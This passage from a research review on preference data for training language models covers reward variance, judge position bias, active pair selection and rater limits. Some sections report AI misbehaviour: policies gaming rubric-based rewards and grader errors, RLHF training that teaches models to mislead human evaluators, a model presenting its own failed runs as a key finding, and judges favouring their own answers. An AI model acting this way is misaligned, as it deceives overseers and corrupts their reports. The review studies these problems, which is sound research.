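| Learned half from its own answers, half from other models' | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from pairs of other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than training on reward models that got a third of the rankings wrong. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with a measure that combined variance and accuracy was 0.94.

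Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Razin and colleagues also found that training with an accurate reward model usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the reference model.

These findings are consistent with *Chasing the Tail*. The paper describes where training ends up, while the variance determines how fast it gets there. Zhang and colleagues' theorem fixes the spread of the scores in advance, so it doesn't cover a reward model that ranks the best answers correctly but gives them almost the same score.

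Reward variance, which depends on the policy as well as the reward model, is another reason to compare strong answers. A reward model that separates good answers from bad ones may produce high variance for a weak policy but low variance once the policy stops writing bad answers. In the medical example, the initial rubric gave both answers 90 percent, so training on those scores would not favor either one. The refined rubric scored them 11 points apart. Zhang and colleagues did not measure reward variance, but larger score differences between good answers may explain part of their gains.

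### When a policy learns to satisfy the rubric

Comparing two good answers closely often shows something that one mentions and the other omits. A rubric built from such differences may reward a policy for mentioning more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined this risk in medicine and science, but with an existing collection of rubrics, not ones refined by Zhang and colleagues' method.

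They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Another 8.6 percent went to criteria about errors or content to avoid. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of error and avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

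Three leading models then compared the trained medical policy with the model it started from. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

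This happened even though a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the criteria during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the policy also exploited grading errors. The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over that run, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger checker. A better checker therefore reduces the exploitation of grading errors, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't list.

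Zhang and colleagues' medical example has a similar imbalance. All nine initial criteria rewarded the presence of something. After refinement, one of the twelve criteria rewarded avoiding a wrong diagnosis, and it carried 3 of the 27 points. The rise in their HealthBench score doesn't rule out the same kind of hacking, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1 percent of that benchmark's weight also rewards presence. However, the win rates of Zhang and colleagues' policies also rose when GPT-4.1 judged them without a rubric. Zhang and colleagues started from a base model with much more room for improvement, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that already followed instructions well.

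### Judges become less consistent as the gap shrinks

Developers who want to compare strong answers directly need judges that can tell those answers apart. A basic test is to swap the order of two answers and see whether the verdict changes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran this test on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models that ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Judges could declare a tie.

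| Judge | Inconsistent verdicts, easy pairs | Inconsistent verdicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from a smaller sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement between raters. In a separate timing study, people took an average of 7.3 minutes on an easy pair and 10.4 minutes on a hard one.

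A fixed preference for the first answer can produce this pattern, because it has little effect when one answer is clearly better. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds 0.5 to the reward of whichever answer comes first.

| Quality gap | No order bias | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 82% | 62% | 72% |
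| 2.2 | 90% | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.9% |

The order decides which answer usually wins in the top row, but changes the win rate by one point in the bottom row. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found the same pattern in more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 language models. The quality gap strongly affected order bias, while text length had a weak effect. But in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), models comparing scientific papers gave only slightly more consistent verdicts when the papers' review scores were further apart.

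The direction and size of position bias vary between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, a result that chance could explain. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark from November, chose whichever answer was shown first in both orders in 15.0 percent of comparisons, and whichever was shown second in 4.2 percent.

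The strongest recent judges are much steadier, at least when one answer is objectively right. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-6 Astra's verdict on 1.5 percent of pairs in RewardBench and 0.9 percent in JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Most of these pairs aren't near-ties, though they may be difficult, because a wrong solution is much worse than a correct one. The results don't show how consistent GPT-6 Astra would be on two equally correct answers that differ in clarity or judgment.

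The same study included JEV, a cheaper judge that returns a probability for each verdict. JEV's verdict changed on 46 percent of pairs when its confidence was below 60 percent, but on 3 of 1,293 pairs when its confidence was at least 90 percent. A developer could use such a judge to find the pairs that need more attention. This wouldn't work with every judge, because 70 percent of Qwen3.5 27B's changed verdicts had a stated confidence of 90 percent or more.

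### How to judge a near-tie

Showing the judge each pair in both orders is now standard. Some evaluations, such as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tests the judges themselves and counts a verdict as correct only if it is right in both orders.

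This rule discards many votes on close pairs, even without order bias. If each vote independently has a 55 percent chance of going to the better answer, two votes will both go to the better answer 30 percent of the time, both go to the worse one 20 percent of the time, and split the other half of the time. The verdicts kept are right 60 percent of the time instead of 55. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judging in both orders cancels order bias but also makes real preferences look weaker. Its measure of how much judges favour their own model family was about three times as high on pairs with consistent verdicts, though those pairs aren't a random sample.

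Averaging keeps more of the information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) used five grades, from +2 when the first answer is much better to −2 when the second is. If *m* is the grade in the original order and *m′* the grade after the swap, then

preference = (m − m′)/2, order bias = (m + m′)/2.

Suppose the judge marks the first answer "much better" in the original order and declares a tie after the answers are swapped. The grades are 2 and 0, so the preference and the order bias are both 1. A rule requiring a win in both orders would record only a tie. This calculation treats the steps between grades as equal, which can distort results near the ends of the scale, according to the paper. For JEV, averaging the probabilities from both orders raised accuracy from 89.9 to 90.7 percent.

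Asking a judge for reasons before its verdict has mixed effects. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer extreme cases of order bias when judges gave no reasons first. Written reasoning may help a judge find a real difference, or it may make the judge stick to its first impression.

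A judge can also apply different standards to different pairs. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16.1 percent. Panels of three models helped less. On hard pairs, a strong panel was inconsistent 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for its best member. Debates between copies of a small Qwen model raised the model's inconsistency rate from 38.6 to 65.1 percent, though debate made a larger Qwen model more consistent.

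Repeated votes help only if they are at least partly independent. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small judges that always chose their most probable output. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, so the repeats added no information. Swapping the order of the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, and on those pairs the original verdicts were right only 47 to 51 percent of the time.

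Different judges can also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate such a bias from quality, however many a developer collects. Order bias is an exception, because a developer can swap the positions without changing the answers. More votes also don't help when judges don't know enough to decide.

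### The price of a reliable verdict

For the lead in a near-tie to equal two standard errors, a developer who collects independent votes needs about

n = 1 / (p − 0.5)²

votes, where *p* is the true share that favours the better answer. Halving the lead quadruples the price. The table adds the time people would need at 10.4 minutes per comparison, as in Feng and colleagues' hard pairs, and the cost of GPT-6 Astra at the $12.18 per 1,000 judgments that Li, Miao and colleagues measured.

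| Share that prefers the better answer | Votes | Human time | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 35 | 6 hours | $0.43 |
| 60% | 100 | 17 hours | $1.22 |
| 55% | 400 | 69 hours | $4.87 |
| 52% | 2,500 | 433 hours | $30 |
| 51% | 10,000 | 1,733 hours | $122 |

These numbers are optimistic. With 400 votes on a 55 percent pair, the observed lead reaches two standard errors only about half the time. To raise that chance to 80 percent, a developer needs about 800 votes. A model's votes are also less useful than their low price suggests, because votes from the same model are not independent. Order bias can make a large sample look like strong evidence for the wrong answer. In the earlier example, if the better answer always came second, it would win only 43 percent of the votes, and 400 votes would usually favor the worse answer.

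A developer rarely needs to establish which of two answers is better when raters prefer one only 52 percent of the time. That preference corresponds to a quality gap of 0.08, so raters would hardly notice if the policy learned to give the worse answer. A 67 percent preference between two strong answers is more worth settling, since doing so takes only 35 votes and the result affects what a well-trained policy will write.

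Developers can also spread votes over many pairs instead of collecting enough on each pair to determine which answer is better. If a reward model can detect the same difference in 400 pairs, such as a clearer explanation, it learns about as much from one vote on each pair as from 400 votes on one pair, and it probably learns more that applies to new prompts. This doesn't work for a difference that matters for only one prompt, such as whether a particular patient needs urgent imaging. In that case, a written criterion can replace hundreds of votes, as long as its writer knows that the difference matters.

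## Whether a pair is hard for the rater or hard for the model

Active selection and filtering for clear pairs conflict only if a pair is as hard for raters as it is for the model, but a model may get a pair wrong even when a rater finds it easy. The rated gap estimates how hard the choice is for raters, and the predicted gap shows how hard it is for the model. Some studies report gains from pairs with small gaps and others from pairs with large gaps, often because they measure different gaps.

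### Four cases

Raters easily choose the Ramaphosa answer, whether or not the model in training can predict that choice. They find the two replies in the story-game example close, and the model may or may not predict that raters will split. This makes four cases, and we can use information theory to measure the value of one more label in each.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If one answer wins with probability *p*, the entropy of the verdict is

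H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at 50 percent and 0.14 bits at 98 percent. Suppose a developer keeps many versions of a reward model, all consistent with the labels so far. The expected information from the next label is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction).

The subtraction takes out the uncertainty that comes from raters' own inconsistency, which would remain even if the developer knew the right version.

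| | Model already predicts the raters | Model is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Clear to raters | Every version predicts 98%: 0 bits | Half predict 98%, half 2%: 0.86 bits |
| Close for raters | Every version predicts 50%: 0 bits | Half predict 60%, half 40%: 0.03 bits |

A comparison provides no information if the model is already certain which answer the rater will choose, or already knows that the rater is equally likely to choose either one. When the model is undecided about which answer is better, a pair with a clear winner to the rater provides almost 30 times as much information as a close one.

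### Questions that are easy to answer and still informative

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues named this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). Earlier methods calculated how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is difficult when there are many. Houlsby and colleagues instead calculated how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label, which gives the same result but needs only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. They extended the method to preferences by treating each pair as a single input to a classifier.

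Houlsby and colleagues also tested a rule that selects the most uncertain predictions without subtracting the noise. It did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. On many real datasets it did as well as BALD, which they took as a sign that those labels contained little noise. Human preferences are much noisier, since raters often disagree even with their own earlier choices.

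*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applied the same formula to robots that learn from people's choices between movements. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be ideal. With volume removal, a method designed to rule out as many possibilities as it can, the robot would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the same movement twice.

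The formula in bits avoids this. If the user follows the Bradley–Terry model and loses one unit of reward for each metre per second away from the ideal, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 gives 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range at the same point but gives 0.76 bits, because most users would clearly prefer one.

In a study with two simulated tasks and a real robot, each participant answered 15 questions from each method. People found the information-based questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that came from those questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only as well as its model of how people choose. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that active learning can be less effective when the developer assumes the wrong kind of preference model.

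### Which gap each study measured

Several results in favour of large gaps, including those for MixDPO, concern the rated gap. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for image generators trained with DPO. A reward model scored four images per prompt, giving six pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest gap worked best, followed by training on all the pairs, and training on the pairs with the smallest gap worked worst.

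The "implicit" gap is harder to interpret because some studies calculate it with a separate model that has already had preference training, rather than with the model being trained. The gap is then a score from another rater. *Less is More* calculated its implicit gaps with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 2,000 randomly chosen labels from the dataset. These gaps correlated only weakly with those from an ordinary reward model.

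The researchers then trained a model of the same size on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. A negative gap means the scoring model gave the rejected answer the higher score. The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

| Pairs selected | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward-model gap, most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
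| Reward-model gap, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward-model gap, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit gap, most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Implicit gap, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |

Pairs with near-zero gaps did worse than randomly chosen pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with negative gaps did worse still. Pairs with the most positive gaps did better than randomly chosen pairs in four of the six.

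In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend using the pairs with the smallest implicit gaps instead. They calculated the gaps with an already aligned Llama 3 model and trained other models on the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps. On four datasets, policies trained with DPO on these pairs had length-adjusted win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than policies trained on random pairs. Reward models gained 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench. The standard error of each policy's win rate is about 1.4 points, so chance could explain any one of the policy gains, though all four were positive.

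Qi and colleagues argue that, among pairs the model ranks correctly, those with a gap near zero produce the largest gradients. But this applies to the gap predicted by the model being trained, and they used gaps from a different model. They also ranked pairs by the signed gap, so their method first selects the pairs where that other model disagrees most with the label. In *Less is More*, training on such pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset both studies used, cut the win rate from 83 to 37 percent.

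The two studies therefore conflict even though both used a separate model to measure the gap. The scoring model in *Less is More* had learned from the dataset's own labels, so a strongly negative gap was more likely to indicate a label inconsistent with the rest. This might explain why such pairs did less harm in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but not why they did better than random ones.

### The alignment-potential metric

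Huang and colleagues combined the two gaps in one score. If DPO reached its ideal solution, the predicted gap would equal the true difference in reward. The distance between the rated gap and the current predicted gap therefore estimates how much the model still has to learn from a pair. A simple version of the score is

rated gap − predicted gap.

This works badly when the label is wrong. In the *Zulu Dawn* example, where the two gaps have opposite signs, the score is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7. That is nearly seven times the dataset's average, and the mislabelled pair would be among the first chosen for training. Huang and colleagues therefore took absolute values:

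alignment potential = |rated gap| − |predicted gap|.

The table compares the two versions on three pairs from their data. In the first, the question was whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same, and both the reward model and the language model strongly preferred the answer "false".

| Pair | Rated gap | Predicted gap | Simple difference | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco sauce | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
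| Story game | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| *Zulu Dawn* | 6.2 | −5.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 |

When the score uses absolute values, the mislabelled pair falls below the dataset's average of about 1.3. A pair scores high only when the rater clearly prefers one answer and the model is undecided, the same combination that is worth 0.86 bits.

To test the metric, Huang and colleagues took preference datasets built from UltraFeedback prompts and kept the top 40 percent of pairs, about 24,000. They trained chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with SimPO. They calculated the predicted gaps from each model's average log-probabilities before training, because DPO's predicted gaps all start at zero. Choosing pairs with large rated gaps beat random choice, as did choosing pairs with small predicted gaps, but choosing by alignment potential did best on every benchmark. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval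 2 was 2.5 points above random choice for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also did best with a different reward model and with DPO in place of SimPO.

A check with GPT-4 supports using absolute values in the score. Huang and colleagues selected the top 10 percent of pairs by each version of the score and sampled 1,000 for GPT-4 to judge. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often when the score used absolute values.

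They also proved that always training on the pair with the largest distance between the two gaps takes fewer than half as many steps as random sampling. But the theorem assumes exact preference probabilities, so it doesn't cover the wrong labels that the absolute values are meant to handle.

Unlike the simpler metrics, this one has a weight that developers have to tune to set how much the predicted gap counts. The metric depends only on the rated gap when the weight is zero and only on the predicted gap when it is very high. Huang and colleagues used weights from 0.5 to 5 in different experiments. In a second test, the models wrote new prompts and answers, and the researchers selected 10,000 pairs either by rated gap alone or by alignment potential. Selecting by alignment potential gave results 2.0 to 4.0 points better for Llama, but the difference for Gemma was between −0.1 and 0.6 points.

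A comparison by a different team from that of *Chasing the Tail* also gave mixed results. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with DPO on selected UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows their AlpacaEval win rates against the same models before DPO.

| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
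|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Reward-model scores | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Alignment potential | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 87.1% | 71.5% |

Zhang and colleagues based their own rule on a measure of whether training on a pair moves a model in the same direction as training on held-out pairs. They split 5,000 pairs into three groups by this measure. The middle group worked best, while the lowest made the model worse at ranking new pairs and the highest made it overfit. A pair's predicted gap after some initial training correlated with the measure at up to 0.67, so the rule keeps pairs with a medium predicted gap. It also compares each pair's loss with its loss under a model trained on the held-out pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another, which fits the view that difficulty depends on the model as well as the rater.

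### When the label contradicts the model

The absolute values also lower the score of pairs that would correct a confident mistake. Suppose a rater favours the Ramaphosa answer by 6.2 and the model favours the Zuma answer by 5.5. The alignment potential is 0.7, the same as for the mislabelled *Zulu Dawn* pair, even though this label is right and the model's preference is badly wrong.

Whether to keep such a pair depends on who is more likely to be wrong. If the model and the rater make mistakes independently, the chance that a label is right when it contradicts the model is as follows:

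| | Rater is right 98% of the time | Rater is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right 98% of the time | 50% | 8% |
| Model is right 80% of the time | 92% | 50% |

Reward models may often disagree with raters. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that a reward model scored the rejected answer at least as high as the chosen one in 20 to 30 percent of pairs in popular datasets. Pairs where the model and the rater disagree are the most useful in the dataset if the raters were careful and the model is weak, but most are labeling errors if the raters were careless and the model is strong.

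### Disagreements that remain

A pair can be easy for the rater but hard for the model, which explains why large rated gaps and small predicted gaps can both help. This distinction doesn't settle every conflict, partly because some methods select pairs before labelling and others afterwards. Suppose 98 percent of the plausible versions of a model predict that A wins 98 percent of the time, and the rest predict the same for B. The expected information from a label is only 0.10 bits, so active selection would skip this pair. If the developer buys the label anyway and it favours B, it provides 1.8 bits, because the chance that B is better rises from 2 to 50 percent. Only a method that uses the label can identify this pair as informative. Huang, Qi and their colleagues all selected pairs that already had labels, so their results don't show which unlabelled pairs a developer should pay for.

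A reward model that labels by its scores gives the same verdict every time, even on a near-tie, so no information is lost to inconsistent labels. An undecided model can then learn as much from a close pair as from a clear one. If people label the same close pair, it may provide only 0.03 bits. Experiments that use reward models as raters may therefore make close pairs look more useful than they would be with human labels.

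DPO also has the problem of likelihood displacement, which a calculation in bits doesn't capture. The same selection of pairs can also suit one training method better than another. A reward model trained on the 10 percent of the Skywork dataset that Qi and colleagues selected scored 75.9 on RewardBench, below the 78.1 it reached with all the data. But a policy trained with DPO won 20.6 percent of the time with the selected pairs, up from 18.1 percent with all the data.

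### An experiment that could settle them

Existing studies change several of these factors at once. A better experiment would vary the rater's difficulty and the model's difficulty separately, with repeated human labels:

1. Collect 20 independent human labels for each pair. Count a pair as clear if at least 19 agree, and as close if neither answer gets more than 13. A pair with a 98 percent win rate would count as clear 94 percent of the time, and one with a 60 percent win rate less than 0.1 percent of the time.
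2. Train several reward models on other data and compare their predictions with the human win rates. Sort the pairs into those the models predict well, those on which they disagree, and those they get confidently wrong. Repeat this with a second base model, so that some pairs are known to one model and new to the other.
3. Draw 2,000 pairs from each of the six combinations, matched for length and average quality. Label them in three ways: with one human label chosen at random, with the majority of the 20, and with a reward model.
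4. Train a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each set, and test both against new human judgments.

This would take at least 240,000 labels, about a sixth of the number Meta collected for Llama 2. *Less is More* found large differences with 2,000 pairs per group, so the groups should be big enough.

If the calculation in bits is a good guide, clear pairs on which the models disagree should be more useful than close ones when people supply the labels. If close pairs do harm with single labels but not with majority labels, wrong labels are the cause. If they harm the policy but not the reward model, the cause is DPO. Pairs that the models get confidently wrong would test the use of absolute values in alignment potential. If those pairs help with majority labels but do harm with single ones, developers should check labels that contradict a model instead of discarding them.

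## What comparisons are worth when raters cannot judge the answers well

A majority vote shows which answer is better only if most raters can tell. As models improve, raters compare medical advice, research reports and programs that they could not have written, and two answers may look equally good to them even when one is much better. An even split can mean that the answers are equal or that the raters missed a difference. A developer can safely ignore the pair if the answers are equal, but if the raters missed a difference, the model can't learn it from their votes.

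### Two reasons for a split vote

Suppose raters pick the better answer with probability

p = σ(gap / s),

where *s* measures how poorly they see quality. It is the inverse of the reliability that Liu and colleagues give each rater for each topic, so the same person might have an *s* of 1 for cooking and 4 for cardiology. One label then carries p(1 − p)/s² of information about the gap.

| Quality gap | *s* | Better answer wins | Information about the gap per label | Labels for a lead of two standard errors |
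|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 62% | 0.015 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.235 | 67 |

When *s* rises from 1 to 4, labels for the pair with a gap of 2 split more evenly, and each label gives about a seventh as much information about the gap. A developer who has only the labels can't distinguish the second row from the third. If the developer assumes that *s* is 1, the estimated gap is 0.5 instead of 2, and the estimated information per label is 16 times too high. An active selection rule might then buy more labels for this pair because the verdict looks uncertain.

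Better raters can show which case it is. Raters with an *s* of 1 will also split 62 to 38 if the gap is 0.5, but will choose the better answer 88 percent of the time if it is 2. About 14 of their labels would separate the two cases by two standard errors. A developer without such raters could plant a known error in one of two otherwise identical answers and count how often the ordinary raters notice.

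The earlier argument that a 52 percent preference is rarely worth settling is weaker when raters may be missing a real difference. If raters see quality well, 52 percent corresponds to a gap of only 0.08, but with an *s* of 25 it corresponds to a gap of 2.

Poor raters can still teach a model a lot when one answer is clearly better. The most informative gap between answers grows in proportion to *s*, which is larger for poorer raters. When *s* rises from 1 to 4, that gap rises from 2.4 to 9.6, and a poor rater's label at 9.6 gives as much information about a feature's weight as a good rater's label at 2.4. Raters who fall behind the models can therefore still give informative labels if developers can find answers that are far enough apart.

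### A bias that more labels cannot remove

Noise increases the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, but more labels do not correct a bias that raters share. Suppose the longer answer is better, and raters see quality well but subtract 0.5 from the longer answer's reward. They then choose the better answer with probability σ(gap − 0.5), which is 43 percent for a reward gap of 0.2 and 92 percent for a gap of 3.

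| Labels | Majority picks the worse answer, gap of 0.2 | Majority picks the worse answer, gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 8% |
| 25 | 77% | less than 0.1% |
| 101 | 93% | less than 0.1% |
| 401 | 99.9% | less than 0.1% |

Collecting more labels makes the wrong verdict on the close pair more certain. Unlike an order bias, this bias doesn't cancel out when the answers are swapped. The clear pair still gets the right verdict, though its estimated gap would be 2.5 instead of 3.

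Bias does more damage when raters judge quality poorly. If *s* rises to 4 but the preference for short answers stays the same, the probability that a better but longer answer wins becomes σ(gap/4 − 0.5). That answer loses more often than it wins whenever the gap is below 2, and with a gap of 3 it wins only 56 percent of the time. As models surpass their raters, superficial preferences can therefore decide more verdicts even if those preferences don't get stronger.

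### Agreement when the gap is small

Raters and judges agree less on close pairs. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, compared an automated judge's scores with 2,990 human choices. When the judge scored two submissions less than two points apart, people chose the higher-scoring one 46.7 percent of the time, which is statistically consistent with an even split. When the scores differed by more than ten points, people chose it 87.0 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore treats a margin of less than two points as a tie.

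Those results don't show whether the close submissions were equally good. The judge agreed with individual annotators more often than two annotators agreed with each other, so human inconsistency probably explains part of the disagreement. The judge may also have missed something the annotators saw.

Some declared ties seem to hide differences. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual annotators declared ties in anywhere from zero to 25.7 percent of aesthetic comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. If every tie had been between equal works, declaring more of them should not have lowered an annotator's agreement with the group.

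### What experts add

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examines errors in dataset labels. It reports agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts reached 0.85, but only after discussing their disagreements, which raised the figure. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both now old models, scored above 0.70. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk reached only 0.07, which means they agreed little more than they would have by guessing.

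*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar difference with newer data. In the study, 165 crowd workers in the United States labelled texts that trained coders had already labelled. The crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts, and their labels matched the coders' less well than language models' labels did. Agreement between models and coders closely followed agreement among the coders, so it was lower on the less reliable tasks.

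Expertise helps less when the task is long and has no single right answer. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four of them in computer science, to rank research reports from six systems. The experts read three reports at a time and spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set. They agreed on 55.0 percent of their preferences, with ties allowed. The benchmark's automated scores correlated at 0.25 with individual rankings and at 0.36 on cases where the experts agreed.

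Hwang and colleagues also found that the depth of an expert's knowledge affected their assessments. In the notation above, someone with a doctorate in computer science may still have a large *s* on questions outside their specialty. More expertise reduces *s*, but experts who see quality equally well may still value different things in a report.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

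A policy trained on people's approval can learn what persuades them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provided early evidence of this. People judged whether a model's answers to questions were correct, before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8 to 48.2 percent with a general reward. Training made people approve of the answers more often without making the model better at the task.

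Noise alone can't explain an error rate of 58.5 percent, because people who guess are wrong half the time. Some feature of the answers must have misled the evaluators. If every answer misled 58.5 percent of people, the majority vote of 25 evaluators would be wrong 81 percent of the time. People also marked more incorrect arguments as correct with full confidence.

The study asked people to judge single answers, not pairs, and its models are more than two years old. Later work shows that the conditions for the problem remain. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained in 2026 won when judges used its rubric and lost when the same judges did not. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tests at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. The model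 then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rater who read only the write-up could easily prefer it to a more modest and accurate report. Neither result measures how often current models fool people, so the 2024 error rates should not be applied to those models.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

Replacing people with language models introduces a different bias, because a judge may favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this self-preference in medicine. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

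average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

A positive number means a judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. This bias averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges. Removing the grading criteria did not eliminate it, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09 places. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

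Each answer was ranked against seven others, so moving up 1.22 places means winning another 17 percent of its comparisons. If the same shift applied to a tie, the judge's own answer would win 67 percent of the time. That corresponds to a reward bias of 0.7, which is larger than the 0.5 that reversed the close pair above.

Much of what earlier studies called self-preference may be poor judgment. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' scores with independent "gold" judgments so that a model would not look biased for writing good answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is not enough. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful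 one from a third model. If the judge chose the substitute just as often, its original choices were not due to a preference for its own work.

On average, this test accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies, but the share varied with the judge's size. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval prompts.

| Judge's parameters | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
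|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing and had no measurable preference for its own answers. The largest made fewer than half as many of these mistakes, but over half of the ones it made came from favouring its own answer. In this family, a stronger judge had less noise and more bias. The models are old and this is one dataset, so the pattern may not hold for current judges.

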